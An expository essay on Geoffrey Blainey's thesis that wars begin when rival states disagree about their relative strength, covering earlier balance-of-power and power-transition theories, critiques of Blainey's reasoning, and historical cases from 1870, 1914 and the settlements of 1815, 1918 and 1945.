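# Blainey's thesis that wars start from disagreement about relative strength

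## Power and war before Blainey: the debate up to 1973

Wars usually begin when two rival states disagree about which is stronger, and usually end when the fighting has led them to agree.

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey set out this thesis in *The Causes of War*, first published in 1973. He had previously written about mining companies and the effect of distance on Australia's development. The book began as a course of lectures at the University of Melbourne, where he was professor of economic history in the late 1960s. According to Paul Monk's essay *Blainey's 'quiet classic' on war and peace* (2025), published in the magazine Rationale, the Vietnam War was causing fierce argument among Blainey's students, and one of their leaders urged him to lecture on the causes of war. He agreed on condition that the class could discuss every war except Vietnam.

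The book that came out of the lectures is a historian's survey rather than a statistical study. A Kirkus reviewer (1973) called it an empirical study of every international war since 1700, when Sweden fought Denmark, and expected the method to be criticised because Blainey argues by setting examples against counter-examples from wars large and small. In his preface, Blainey admitted that he had originally been convinced by some of the explanations he now thought weakened or refuted. New editions followed in 1977 and 1988. According to Simon & Schuster, the third edition added a discussion of the Second World War and the road towards nuclear war. Blainey added the wars in Ukraine and Gaza to the fourth edition in 2025, as Geoffrey Lehmann notes in his review, *The Paradoxes of War*.

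### Relative strength, preponderance and parity

Relative strength means how two rivals would fare against each other in a war. The size of their forces is only part of it. In the eighteenth century France had the larger army and Britain the larger navy, and nobody could predict the result of a war between them by counting regiments and ships, because it also depended on where they fought, who joined in, and which government could keep paying for longer.

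Preponderance is a distribution of power in which one side is clearly stronger, and parity is one in which the two sides are roughly equal. Britain and France went through something like both within forty years. By the end of the Seven Years War in 1763, Britain had clearly won at sea and overseas, although the fighting in Europe had ended in stalemate. Blainey counts the next fifteen years as a time of British preponderance over France, which the revolt of the American colonies ended. In 1802, when the two governments signed the Peace of Amiens, France dominated the continent and Britain the sea, and a decade of war had not settled which was stronger. That was perhaps as close to parity as two such different states can come, and the peace lasted little more than a year.

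In the example of 1802, Britain and France may have been equal, or one may have been stronger without anyone being able to tell. Equality and uncertainty often occur together, since a small difference in strength is harder to see than a large one. But two equal states can know that they are equal, and a state can be much weaker than its neighbour while its leaders believe otherwise.

### The case for an even balance

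For much of the period Blainey studied, the accepted view was that an even balance of power favoured peace. Diplomats wrote the phrase "balance of power" into the treaties of Utrecht, which ended the War of the Spanish Succession in 1713, and later generations treated such a balance as the usual way to keep Europe at peace.

On this reasoning, a government thinking of attacking will go ahead only if it expects to win without losing more than it can bear. Against an equal, it has to reckon with a long war, heavy losses and a fair chance of defeat. Its rival has to reckon with the same, so both hold back. Against a much weaker neighbour these restraints disappear, and the neighbour's safety depends on the stronger state's goodwill. So when one state grows too strong, the others should arm or form an alliance until the two sides are level again. European governments seemed to do this in their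 coalitions against Louis XIV and Napoleon.

The term "balance of power" has always had more than one meaning. Newspapers use it for any distribution of power, even or uneven. Diplomats have also used it for a Europe in which no single state could conquer all the others, though many pairs of neighbours might still be very unequal. The narrower doctrine that matters for Blainey's argument is that peace is safest when two rival states or alliances are about equally strong.

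Even in this form, the doctrine rests on two assumptions that its defenders seldom examined. The first is that governments with equal armies recognize them as equal. The second is that even odds discourage governments from fighting. A cautious cabinet will worry about the one-in-two chance of ruin, but an ambitious or desperate one may think the odds of victory rather good.

### Organski and the rising challenger

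The political scientist A. F. K. Organski reversed the doctrine in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*, arguing that parity was dangerous and preponderance kept the peace. Scholars call his account power transition theory.

Organski pictured international politics as a pyramid. One dominant state stands at the top, a few great powers come below it, and under them are the middling states, the small states and the dependencies. The dominant state has had the largest say in trade rules, borders and alliances, and it benefits from them, so it has little reason to start a major war. The states far below it may resent the arrangement, but they are too weak to fight a major war over it as long as the gap in power stays wide.

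The danger arises when a large second-rank state industrialises and its population and output begin to count for more. If its leaders are content with the existing order, they have little to gain by upsetting it, and their state may overtake the dominant one peacefully. If they are dissatisfied, they want a place in the world to match their new strength, which the dominant state is unlikely to give up willingly. War is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger approaches equality with the dominant state. Later writers on the theory most often examined the rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914. Nearly all their other cases are also European and later than the 1820s, which is a narrow base for a general theory of war.

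Believers in the balance of power see parity as a resting point at which both sides are content to stop, whereas Organski sees it as a moment in a process, when one state is passing another and both governments can see the trend. Their disagreement is harder to settle than it looks because two states are at parity whether they have been equal for fifty years or only since last year.

It is also odd that Organski expected the challenger to attack while it was still the weaker side, rather than wait until it was ahead. The political scientist Robert North offered an explanation in his part of *Conflict*, a 1960s encyclopedia entry by Murray, North and colleagues. North explained whether an agreement between two parties lasts by their relative strength and how dissatisfied each is with the terms. When the parties are equally strong and equally dissatisfied, but both think a breach would be too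 damaging, he expected the agreement to survive while both bent its provisions. This is close to the traditional view of the balance of power. When a weak and frustrated party begins to gain strength, he expected it to strike before it had drawn level, because it would run considerable risks to escape the relationship. He added that such a party tends to overestimate the harm it can do to the other.

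North put all this forward as hypotheses and did not test them. But in his last remark he introduced mistaken judgements of strength by decision-makers, which neither the believers in the balance of power nor Organski had made central to their accounts.

### Fighting as a way of finding out

Blainey drew on a passage in *The Sociology of Conflict*, a 1904 essay by Georg Simmel, a founder of sociology who was then lecturing in philosophy in Berlin. Simmel observed that some people fight to discharge hostility, and only a fight will satisfy them. Others fight to get something, such as a possession or an enemy's submission, and have no reason to fight if they can get it as well by other means. Simmel thought the most effective safeguard against fights over gain was "the exact knowledge of the comparative strength of the two parties", but that the parties could very often obtain this knowledge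 only by fighting.

Simmel did not spell out why such knowledge would prevent a fight, but the reasoning is simple. If both parties know that the first would win, the second can hand over roughly what it would lose anyway, and both avoid the damage of fighting. If the second party thinks it might win, it will refuse, and only defeat is sure to change its mind, which is too late to prevent the fight.

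Simmel's essay is about struggle in general, including castes, lawsuits, games and warring tribes, and its sentence about comparative strength does not single out states. Blainey read that sentence as a truth about international relations. He also noticed an irony in Simmel's life. In 1914 Simmel moved to Strasbourg, which Germany had annexed after defeating France in 1871, and he was living there when the two countries went to war again and tested their comparative strength.

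Lewis Coser, an American sociologist, took up Simmel's idea half a century later. In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), he argued that conflict inside a group can be useful because it reveals how strong the opposing interests are. When a union strikes, for example, it rejects the bargain under which its members have been working. After some weeks, the union and the employer have each learned how long the other can hold out, and they can make a new bargain that reflects this. Coser argued that conflict tends to help a group when the parties still share the basic values on which their relationship rests, and threatens to break the group apart when they do not. Two states on the edge of war share much less than a union and an employer do, so his argument does not automatically apply to wars.

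In 1961 Coser wrote about how conflicts end, and this time he discussed wars. He argued that a losing side has to recognise that it is losing, and may need a visible sign before it can. *How Wars End*, a survey of hypotheses, lists several of Coser's "markers", including the capture of a capital city or a charismatic leader, and an army's arrival at a particular boundary.

Nicholas Timasheff came even closer to Blainey's position. In *War and Revolution* (1965), he described war as a means of resolving a conflict between states by "measuring the relative strength of the parties". American Foreign Relations' *Peacemaking and the perils of victory* quotes this and places Timasheff in a line of writers who believed that the defeated side makes the peace, since the war continues until that side accepts the result. The idea of war as a measurement of relative strength was therefore in print eight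 years before Blainey's book.

Paul Kecskemeti, another writer in that line, wrote that war "modifies (or clarifies)" the bargaining strength of the two sides, in a passage that Oberst quotes in *Why Wars End* (1992). A campaign clarifies strength if it shows that an army was weak all along, and modifies it if it wrecks an army that was strong at the start. Either way, the two governments may end up agreeing about who is stronger. But if the war has changed the strength of the armies, its result is a poor guide to what the governments could have known beforehand, which somewhat weakens Simmel's point.

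### What the argument over distribution left out

Blainey also drew on the economist Kenneth Boulding, who held that threats are as basic to politics as exchange is to economics. According to the Hoover Institution's review of Blainey's book, he relied heavily on this insight. A threat is a promise to harm the other side unless it gives way. It can keep the peace if the other side believes it and yields, but it can lead to war if the other side thinks the threat is empty or expects to win. How well a threat works in a negotiation therefore depends on how strong the other government believes the one making the threat to be.

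The debate over parity and preponderance seems incomplete because both Organski and believers in the balance of power wrote largely as if governments could see how power was distributed. Blainey made this complaint against the doctrine of the even balance, which he called the orthodox theory. Its supporters assumed that statesmen could compare military capabilities with some objectivity, but he doubted that anyone could do so before a war. In his view, national leaders' beliefs about the distribution of power were what counted.

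Two governments can agree or disagree about their relative strength whether their states are equal or unequal. Suppose two states are equally strong, so that each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war between them. If both governments know this, their estimates of their own chances add up to 100 per cent, and they agree about their relative strength. If each government puts its own chance at 70 per cent, the estimates add up to 140 per cent, and at least one must be wrong. Now suppose the states are very unequal, with true chances of 80 and 20 per cent. If both governments know this, the estimates again add up to 100 per cent. If the weaker government believes its chance is 60 per cent, while the stronger correctly estimates 80, the total is again 140 per cent.

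Two governments can agree or disagree about their relative strength whether they are equally or unequally matched, so the true odds alone don't show whether they disagree. Sociologists from Simmel to Timasheff had seen that opponents often discover their relative strength by fighting. Blainey brought that observation into the debate about the balance of power and examined the wars since 1700 to see what the leaders on each side had believed when the wars began.

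## The Causes of War, 1973: war as a dispute over who is stronger

### From crisis to war and back

In "The Abacus of Power", a chapter of *The Causes of War*, Blainey explained the outbreak of war by comparing diplomacy with trade. A foreign minister is like a merchant who buys and sells boundaries, spheres of influence and commercial concessions for his country. His government has a buying price and a selling price for each. If two governments' prices meet, they sign a treaty. If the prices are too far apart, the deal fails, even when both countries badly need it.

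Each government decides what to demand by estimating its bargaining power. Suppose two states claim the same province. If they agree about who would win a war over it, the expected loser can give way without a fight. But if both expect to win, both demand most of the province, and no treaty can satisfy them both.

Blainey thought that a breakdown in diplomacy and the war that follows have the same cause. The confidence that makes each government refuse the other's terms also makes it expect victory. Historians often write that the breakdown led to war, which Blainey compared to explaining that the end of winter led to spring.

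Once the war begins, both governments see how their armies perform. The losing side reduces its demands until both sides can accept similar terms, and the enemies negotiate. Blainey therefore reversed the historians' phrase that the breakdown of diplomacy leads to war. In a conclusion quoted by Lehmann, he wrote that "the breakdown of war leads to diplomacy".

In Blainey's argument, a disagreement about relative strength is dangerous only when the two states also have a serious dispute. He supposed that Prussia and Afghanistan in the nineteenth century had completely contradictory ideas of their own bargaining power, which did no harm because they had so little to do with each other. The same contradiction was dangerous between Prussia and France because they were neighbours. Blainey said little about where serious disputes come from. The Hoover Institution's reviewer observed that he makes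 no claims about what motivates states and considers their motives unimportant.

### The overvalued currency

Blainey also compared a diplomatic crisis with a currency crisis. Under the fixed exchange rates that lasted until the early 1970s, a government promised to keep its currency at a set value against others. If Britain imported far more than it could pay for, the pound was worth less than its official rate, and the government eventually had to discourage imports or lower the rate. Similarly, a government overvalues its bargaining power when it expects more from a negotiation than it could get by fighting.

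Blainey's comparison between diplomatic and currency crises is most useful where the two differ. A finance minister has statistics that show a deficit and whether the remedy is working, but a foreign minister has nothing comparable, so a government may not notice that its power has declined. Blainey added that a government finds it less humiliating to devalue its money than to admit weakness to an armed rival. A country in a currency crisis cannot avoid some punishment, whereas one that overrates its power can avoid it completely, as long as its rivals do not insist on war. Blainey described such a country as living beyond its means, which it may do for a long time while crises become more frequent.

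Blainey gave three reasons why a government might refuse to yield. It may predict that its rival does not want war, overestimate its own military power, or fear that yielding would weaken its hold on power at home. Only the second is plainly a mistake about relative strength. A government can know that it would lose a war and still refuse to yield, because it thinks the rival is bluffing or because its leaders would lose office if they gave in. Blainey used "bargaining power" to cover all three reasons, but elsewhere wrote "relative strength" as though it meant the same thing, so his famous thesis is narrower than his argument for it.

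### What goes into an estimate

Blainey named seven main influences on leaders' estimates of their relative strength. *Blainey: The Causes of War* (2009), a reader's summary, quotes his list. The list is a single sentence, so the explanations here of how each influence works are partly inference.

- Military strength, and the ability to use it in the chosen zone of war. A large navy makes a government more confident about a war over an island, but hardly affects its chances in a war over an inland province.
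- Predictions of how outside nations will behave. A government grows more confident if it expects an ally to join in or the enemy's ally to stay out. Two rivals can both be counting on the same neutral country.
- Perceptions of unity or discord, at home and in the enemy's country. A rebellion ties down troops and may tempt a neighbour to attack.
- Memory or forgetfulness of what war is like. People who remember the last war expect the next one to be costly, and as memories fade a short and cheap war becomes easier to imagine.
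- Perceptions of prosperity, and of whether the economy can sustain the kind of war the leaders have in mind. According to the Hoover Institution's reviewer, Blainey found that war became more likely as optimism about an economic recovery grew.
- Nationalism and ideology, which can persuade leaders that their own soldiers will fight harder than the enemy's.
- The personality and mental qualities of the leaders who weigh the evidence. A cautious cabinet and a reckless one may draw opposite conclusions from the same report.

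According to *Blainey's "The causes of war"* (Ned K., 2026), the fourth edition has an eighth factor, intelligence and counterintelligence. Spies can correct a government's estimate of its enemy, and counterintelligence can keep the enemy's estimate wrong.

An event may change one side's estimate of relative strength but not the other's. Blainey's "death-watch wars" of the eighteenth century began this way. When a new ruler took a kingdom's throne or unrest broke out there, rival governments often concluded that the kingdom was now much weaker and raised their demands. The kingdom's own government refused to believe this and usually bargained as if nothing had changed, so each side asked for far more than the other would give.

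Some of the factors concern the losses a war would bring more than the chance of winning it. Memories of the last war make a general less willing to fight, even though they may not change his opinion of the enemy's army. Blainey allowed for this. *The Web of War; Ch 8 "The Abacus of Power"* (2007), a set of reading notes, quotes him as writing that agreement also depends on predicting "the costs and profits of fighting rather than negotiating". His list omits the profits, however, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the history blog Jane Takes On History. A government may accept poor odds for something it values very highly.

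Blainey also gave no rule for combining the factors. If an army is strong but the treasury is empty, a historian cannot tell from the list whether the government felt confident. After almost any war, one could find at least one factor that encouraged each side.

### Why the same theory has to explain peace

Blainey complained that for every thousand pages on the causes of war there was less than one directly on the causes of peace. Most writers assumed that peace was normal and needed no explanation. He challenged this assumption by citing the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin, who estimated in 1937 that England had been at war somewhere for 56 of every 100 years since William the Conqueror, and Russia for 46 since 901.

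It is harder for a theory to explain both war and peace than to explain war alone. If people have an innate love of fighting, they presumably have it in peacetime too, so that love cannot explain why two countries fight in one decade and not in the next. Blainey also looked at war-weariness, the idea that nations stay at peace because the last war exhausted them. Historians had used it to explain the long European peace after 1815, but he wrote that they offered no explanation for the equally striking peace after 1871.

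Blainey explains both war and peace by how rivals estimate their relative strength. They fight when their estimates conflict and stop when the estimates agree. Pell (2011), in *Summary Critique*, quotes him as describing peace and war as "alternating phases of a relationship" in which one must see rival nations as pairs. Therefore, no fact about one country, such as its form of government or its economy, can explain a war until one knows what its rival thought.

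Blainey favored preponderance because two sides are more likely to agree about a wide gap in strength than a narrow one. The gap is widest and clearest at the end of a decisive war, which he compared to a ledger that both sides have audited and signed. He therefore expected decisive wars to bring longer peace than indecisive ones, and thought severe peace treaties more likely to last than lenient ones.

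Even then, the agreement rarely lasted a generation. Memories of the war faded, and new leaders blamed the old ones for the defeat. Armies reorganised, alliances shifted and economies grew at different rates, until the defeated nation regained its confidence.

A preponderance of power does not guarantee that states agree about their relative strength, and peace is possible without preponderance. In his chapter on nuclear weapons, Blainey concluded that peace was likely to continue in a heavily armed world if no superpower or alliance believed it could win by using its arms. The cause of peace after a decisive war is also hard to identify. The victors often disarm the loser or occupy its territory, so the loser may keep the peace because it has no army, whatever its leaders think about relative strength.

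### Accident and blame

Blainey also concluded that no war is accidental, which surprised many readers. He argued that governments choose to fight, even though they do not intend the length of the war, the number of deaths, or their own defeat. Lehmann agrees, and adds that the leaders of 1914 were fully aware of what they were doing when they made their decisions. Blainey's conclusion is easier to accept if "accidental" means that nobody decided to go to war. His theory still allows for accidents such as a false report or a misread signal, which could change what a government believes and lead it to choose a war it would otherwise have avoided.

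Blainey also concluded that blaming one nation for a war explains very little. A war needs at least two nations willing to fight, since either could end it by giving in. This is reasonable as an account of causes, because one government's demand leads to war only if another refuses it. But Blainey's reviewers thought he took the point too far. Lehmann considers it almost impossible not to blame Vladimir Putin emphatically for the war in Ukraine. The Hoover reviewer objected to a passage that would make Poland the culprit in 1939 for refusing concessions smaller than German strength could have justified. The reviewer replied that a strong power is not entitled to whatever it demands from a weak one.

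The reviewers' argument is more convincing, and accepting it leaves the rest of the theory intact. Incompatible estimates of relative strength can explain why a crisis ended in war even if one government is to blame for making the demand. If a strong state judges its chances correctly and a weak one overrates its own, only the weak state has miscalculated, though the strong one may well be the aggressor.

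### Two theories Blainey rejected

Blainey called the belief that trade brings peace the Manchester theory, after the English city whose politicians Richard Cobden and John Bright championed free trade. They hoped that commerce, travel and the exchange of ideas would remove the misunderstandings that lead to war. Blainey answered that the First World War began at the height of a boom in world exports. According to Lehmann, trade made up about 8 per cent of world output in 1839 and 14 per cent in 1913, a level it did not reach again until 1974.

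The example of 1914 proves that heavy trade cannot always prevent war, but not that trade has no effect, since there might have been more wars without it. Blainey argues more generally that countries in close contact have more to bargain over, so it matters more that they agree about their relative strength. Trade increases contact but does not necessarily bring their estimates of that strength closer together.

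The scapegoat theory holds that rulers start foreign wars to distract their people from trouble at home. Its supporters often quote Vyacheslav Plehve, the Russian interior minister in 1904, who allegedly said that Russia needed "a little victorious war" to hold back revolution. Blainey doubted this example and others like it. He also thought the theory was wrong about how unrest affects leaders. They usually know that a divided country is poorly placed to fight a war, so unrest makes them less optimistic. A war may also deepen the divisions.

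This is hard to reconcile with the death-watch wars, in which troubled kingdoms refused to admit that they were weaker. Blainey can hold both views only if unrest has different effects in different cases. Peace is more likely when the troubled government recognises its weakness and becomes more willing to make concessions, while war is more likely when it does not and its rivals see an opportunity. The theory cannot predict which will happen without evidence of what the government believed.

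### Is the argument circular?

That need for evidence raises the most serious logical problem with the thesis. If historians' only evidence that two governments disagreed is that they fought, then "wars begin when rivals disagree" is true by definition and explains nothing. The same problem arises with the end of a war if the only sign that the enemies now agree is that they have stopped fighting.

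Blainey sometimes came close to treating defeat as proof of miscalculation. He dismissed miscalculation as an explanation of war because at least one nation had miscalculated its bargaining power on the eve of every war, and concluded that "in that sense every war comes from a misunderstanding". But a government can lose a war without having miscalculated. Suppose a government and its enemy both put the government's chance of victory at 30 per cent, and the government fights and loses. The two agreed about their relative strength, and the loser knew it was taking a gamble.

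To avoid circular reasoning, historians need evidence of beliefs that dates from before the fighting. Cabinet minutes, staff estimates, private letters and ambassadors' reports are better than speeches, because a government that hopes to frighten its rival will sound confident in public whatever it thinks. Preparations are also useful evidence, since an army that marches without winter clothing presumably expects the war to end before winter. The evidence has to come from both sides and address the same questions: who would win, how long the war would take, and how much would be lost in lives and money.

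Blainey used documents from before the wars he studied and accepted that they could prove him wrong. Some critics of the first edition argued that Japan's expectations before its attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 contradicted one of his main conclusions, and Blainey wrote a new chapter to answer them. In the preface to the third edition, he compared his argument to scaffolding that would collapse if one major timber came loose, though he believed it was still standing. If the thesis were true by definition, the critics' evidence about Japan could not have counted against it.

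Blainey's thesis is harder to refute if conflicting expectations are defined broadly. In some wars both sides expected to win. In others, according to the publisher's description of Blainey's 2025 edition, one side expected to win and the other expected at least to avoid defeat. Those expectations also conflict, but "avoiding defeat" could mean anything from a stalemate to bare survival, and a broader reading leaves fewer wars that could count against the thesis.

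### A weak claim and a strong one

Blainey's thesis can be read as a weak claim, that rivals commonly disagree about their relative strength before they go to war, or as a strong claim, that this disagreement decides whether a crisis ends in war or peace. Blainey writes in his best-known sentence that wars "usually" begin with such a disagreement, which commits him only to the weak claim, but his argument about the causes of peace requires the strong one.

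The strong claim needs more careful wording, because some disagreements are harmless. If each of two governments thinks it has only a 30 per cent chance of winning, they disagree, but both will be eager to settle. In *Rationalist Theories of War*, a set of university lecture notes, Slantchev (2014) specifies that both sides have to be too optimistic, and by enough to outweigh what they expect the war to cost. Political scientists use the term mutual optimism when both sides expect to do so well in a war that they cannot both be right. Blainey partly anticipated this correction, since he thought war unlikely when neither nation was confident of victory or when both expected a long fight.

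A survey of wars alone, however complete, can support only the weak claim. In a hypothetical set of 100 serious crises, 20 end in war, and researchers find mutual optimism before 18 of those wars. If they also find it in 72 of the 80 crises that end peacefully, it is present in 90 per cent of each group and cannot explain why some crises end in war and others do not. If they find it in only 8 of the peaceful crises, then 18 of the 26 crises with mutual optimism end in war, compared with 2 of the 74 without it.

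Even that result would leave some doubt about whether the optimism came before the decision to fight. A government that has already decided on war for other reasons, such as fear of a rival's growth or a leader's ambition, may then persuade itself that it will win and ask its generals for encouraging reports. Its optimism would appear in documents from shortly before the war without having caused the war. To rule this out, a historian would have to show that the leaders were confident before they decided to fight.

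## The historical evidence: Blainey's wars since 1700 and the statistical tests that followed

Blainey set out much of his evidence about leaders' expectations in a chapter called "Dreams and Delusions of a Coming War". The outbreak of the First World War is his best-known example. In *Causes of War* (1999), the American political scientist Stephen Van Evera cited Blainey's examples and added many more.

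### What leaders expected in 1914

In early August 1914 the Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell. His general staff expected to crush France in four weeks and to finish off Russia and Britain within four months. Russian officers talked of winning in two or three months, and some boasted of reaching Berlin in six weeks. French leaders also expected a quick victory, and the British general James Grierson thought Germany would be "easy prey" for Britain and France. Austria-Hungary and Russia each expected to beat the other.

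Some of these statements are better evidence than others. The Kaiser was speaking to soldiers on their way to the front and could hardly have told them to expect defeat. The Bavarian ambassador in Berlin, who had no such reason to sound confident, recorded on 31 July that the general staff counted on conquering France in four weeks, and two days later that military circles felt absolute confidence. A remark by Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, is more useful still, because he made it on 18 July, before Austria-Hungary had sent its ultimatum to Serbia. Jagow said that Russia was not ready to strike, and that the more boldly Austria behaved and the more strongly Germany supported it, the more likely Russia was to stay quiet. He was giving his judgement of Russian strength as a reason to support Austria, nearly two weeks before the fighting spread beyond Serbia.

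German planning relied on similar assumptions. According to the Open University's *What Was the Schlieffen Plan*, Alfred von Schlieffen, an earlier chief of the general staff, had estimated that Germany could win in the west in about six weeks. He thought Russia would mobilise so slowly that a small force could hold the east in the meantime.

In 1914 the two sides disagreed about who would win, but they mostly agreed, wrongly, that the war would be short. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons that Britain would suffer little more by fighting than by standing aside. Such a shared mistake makes war more likely for a different reason than disagreement about relative strength does, because a government will accept worse odds of winning if it expects to suffer little from the war.

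At least one writer, the Warsaw banker Ivan Bloch, had foreseen what the war would be like. He published a six-volume study of future war in 1897 and 1898, and an English translation followed in 1899. As Lehmann recounts, Bloch expected a war between industrial states to be "long and murderous". He thought rifle fire would be so fast and accurate that soldiers would need the spade as much as the rifle, to dig trenches along enormous fronts. The First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online quotes his forecast of a "catastrophe which would destroy all existing political organisations".

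Blainey held that the policymakers of 1914 ignored Bloch, but The National Interest's *The Great War* suggests that this is only partly true. Most professional soldiers knew of Bloch's study, even if they had not read it. They had studied the American Civil War and the Russo-Japanese War, they understood how much the new weapons helped a defender, and they believed that no economy could sustain a long war. Unlike Bloch, they concluded that the next war would therefore have to be short, and the general staffs looked for ways to win it quickly. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the German general staff in 1914, had once predicted a long war, yet his staff made no plans for one.

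Moltke's case shows why it is hard to record what "Germany" expected. A general can fear a long war and still stake everything on a short one, and a historian has to decide which was his estimate. The governments were also under pressures besides confidence. Van Evera lists 1914 among the wars that plausibly arose from a belief that moving first would bring an advantage. That belief could have pushed a government into war even if its hopes of victory were modest.

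### France and Prussia in 1870

In July 1870 France declared war on Prussia after a quarrel over whether a Prussian prince might take the Spanish throne. Blainey wrote that each country was relatively confident it would defeat the other. The French foreign minister, the Duc de Gramont, boasted that French troops would be on the Rhine in a few days. Van Evera, citing Blainey, notes that the French army gave its officers maps of Prussia but none of France. The maps are stronger evidence of French confidence than the boast, since an army that thought it might have to retreat would want maps of its own country. The French also hoped for help from Austria-Hungary and Italy, which never came. After about six weeks of war, the Prussians captured Napoleon III and his army at Sedan.

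French confidence was mistaken, but it would have been reasonable a few years earlier. John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, shows in *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), that France was considerably richer than Prussia from 1816 until the late 1860s. German steel production overtook French production only in 1870. Prussia had 19.3 million people in 1865, while the Germany that Bismarck built around it had 34.6 million in 1870. A French minister relying on what he had learned about Prussia as a younger man would have badly underestimated the enemy.

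This is how Blainey thought estimates go wrong, with one government keeping an old valuation after the facts have changed. But the figures also fit the theory of Organski, who expected war when one state was overtaking another, so the war of 1870 can't show which of them was right.

Van Evera concluded that at least some false optimism about military power preceded every major war since 1740. The French Revolutionary War of 1792 is one of his better examples because he has evidence from both sides. The revolutionaries in Paris expected Prussia and Austria to collapse easily. A Prussian leader advised officers not to buy too many horses, because they would soon beat the French "army of lawyers" and be home by autumn.

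For many other wars, though, Van Evera quotes mainly the side that lost. This evidence is still useful, because the winner's confidence was often justified and the loser's mistake was enough to make their expectations conflict. A more serious problem is that some of the losers did not start the war. In 1940 the Dutch expected to hold their main defensive line for three months, and the Germans broke it in three days. Hitler would presumably have invaded even if the Dutch had been pessimistic.

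A government under attack can still choose whether to resist. Germany invaded Denmark and Norway on the same day in April 1940. Denmark surrendered within hours, while Norway fought on because, according to Van Evera, it expected prompt British aid. Denmark was also much harder to defend, so the comparison is imperfect, but it supports Blainey's view that a war needs two governments willing to fight, and that each one's willingness depends partly on how it expects to fare.

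### The settlements of 1815, 1918 and 1945

Blainey drew his evidence about peace from how wars ended. He named the four general European wars of the last three centuries with the most decisive outcomes, which ended in 1815, 1871, 1918 and 1945. He pointed to the fates of the losing rulers: the British sent Napoleon to an island in the South Atlantic, Napoleon III went into exile in England and Wilhelm II in Holland, and Hitler killed himself.

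By this standard 1918 belongs with 1815 and 1945, yet Germany was at war with Britain and France again after only two decades. Lehmann contrasts the decisive defeats of 1815 and 1945 with Germany's defeat in 1918, which he calls indecisive, and treats the Second World War as further proof of Blainey's proposition. So Blainey and Lehmann both think the theory fits the case, but they classify it in opposite ways. If historians may call a war indecisive because the peace after it failed, no failed peace can count against the theory.

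Blainey explained the aftermath of 1918 differently. Germany was weak in the 1920s and France had the bargaining power, so the two could settle their differences. When Germany rearmed in the 1930s, its leaders' estimate of its strength conflicted with what British and French leaders believed about their own. On this account, the victory in 1918 was decisive, but the agreement about relative strength that it produced soon ended.

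There is a good case that many Germans never accepted the result. In November 1918 the German army was still on foreign soil, and it marched home under its own officers. A legend soon spread that politicians and revolutionaries had betrayed an undefeated army. Few Germans could have believed anything similar in 1945, when the Allies had overrun the whole country and taken over its government. After defeating France in 1815, the allies put a king of their choosing back on the throne and occupied part of the country for three years. The three cases therefore suit Blainey's theory fairly well if "decisive" means that the losers believed they had lost. To avoid relying on hindsight, a historian would have to look for that belief in the first years after the war.

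The same cases give less support to Blainey's view that severe treaties last longer than lenient ones. The settlement of 1815 left France with roughly its borders of 1790, and within three years France had rejoined the councils of the great powers. The Treaty of Versailles in 1919 took territory from Germany and limited its army to 100,000 men, but it failed much sooner. The victors did not enforce Versailles, which could explain its failure, but in that case enforcement may matter more than severity.

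Too many things changed at once after 1945 for anyone to attribute the peace to agreement about relative strength. Mearsheimer notes that the United States kept troops in West Germany and Japan through the Cold War and did not let either build the forces of a great power. Both countries also depended on American protection against the Soviet Union.

### The missing crises

Nearly all of this evidence comes from wars, so it doesn't show how optimistic governments were in crises that ended peacefully. At Fashoda in 1898, for example, Britain and France came close to war over a fort on the upper Nile. The French government knew that its navy was much weaker than Britain's, and it withdrew. This fits Blainey's thesis, but a few hand-picked cases can't prove it, whether they are crises or wars.

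Munich is a more difficult example. Blainey suggested that if Simmel had been alive during the crisis of 1938, he might have predicted that Germany and its rivals would resolve their contradictory estimates through war. Instead, the crisis ended in a settlement, and war came a year later. A likely reason, which Van Evera mentions, is that British civilians exaggerated the strength of the German air force. If so, the British gave way partly because they overestimated Germany, and the two governments' estimates were closer than Blainey implied. Munich would then fit his theory, but only with a corrected account of what the leaders believed.

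Van Evera admitted that he had not systematically measured optimism in peacetime, but he thought it fair to conclude from a general reading of history that false optimism was much less common then than before wars. He argued that governments in peacetime more often overestimate their opponents. His examples include three British panics about the French navy between 1847 and 1861, and American fears of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union in the 1950s.

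These episodes are real, but they only weakly support the comparison. Armed services and politicians who want larger budgets have good reason to exaggerate a rival's strength in peacetime, and historians are more likely to remember the panics. More importantly, ordinary peacetime is the wrong baseline for the eve of war, because a government may be gloomy while its budget is under discussion and grow confident once a crisis begins, whether or not the crisis ends in war.

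Van Evera rejected the rule that a theory of war should also be tested on cases of peace, writing that he had never found such rules useful and that his case studies broke them all. But those case studies tested three of his other hypotheses, such as that war is more likely when conquest is easy. For false optimism he relied on his survey of wars, which supports his claim that false optimism is "nearly necessary" for war but cannot establish how often it leads to war.

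Jack Levy, another American political scientist, had approached the subject more cautiously in *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983), an article in *World Politics*. He distinguished between mistakes about an enemy's capabilities, mistakes about its intentions, and mistakes about what other states will do. Each can lead to war in a different way, and only under certain conditions. A government that underestimates its enemy's army may become overconfident. One that exaggerates the enemy's hostility may attack out of fear, even if it judges the enemy's army correctly. In 1914, many Germans misjudged a third state, Britain, which they hoped would stay neutral. Levy's distinctions make it harder to count every wartime surprise as evidence for Blainey. To show that a misperception caused a war, a historian has to argue that the government would have chosen differently without it.

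In *The War Puzzle Revisited*, John Vasquez objected to the usual method of studying war, in which a single scholar reviews a number of wars, reflects on what they have in common and reaches a conclusion. He thought this had produced insightful suggestions but "little real evidence". The complaint fits Blainey's book closely. Vasquez preferred to start from the findings of researchers who had tested specific hypotheses on large sets of data, and to treat those findings as clues.

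Vasquez used the clues to develop an explanation that does not rest on estimates of strength. He found that wars between equals usually grow out of territorial disputes between neighbours, when both sides respond by making alliances, building up arms and threatening each other. Each step increases hostility and makes compromise harder, until giving in becomes unthinkable, especially to an equal. On this account, two rivals might agree exactly about their relative strength and still fight.

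### Tests that include peaceful pairs of states

In the 1970s, researchers began to deal with the missing cases by studying pairs of states whether or not they fought. In the most common design, each pair is one observation per year. France and Prussia from 1868 to 1870 are three observations, and war begins only in 1870. Researchers can then test whether war begins more often in pairs with some feature, such as a common border or roughly equal power.

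To measure power, most of these studies use an index from the Correlates of War project, which the American political scientist J. David Singer founded in the 1960s. The index combines six figures for each state:

- total population
- urban population
- iron and steel production
- energy consumption
- military personnel
- military spending

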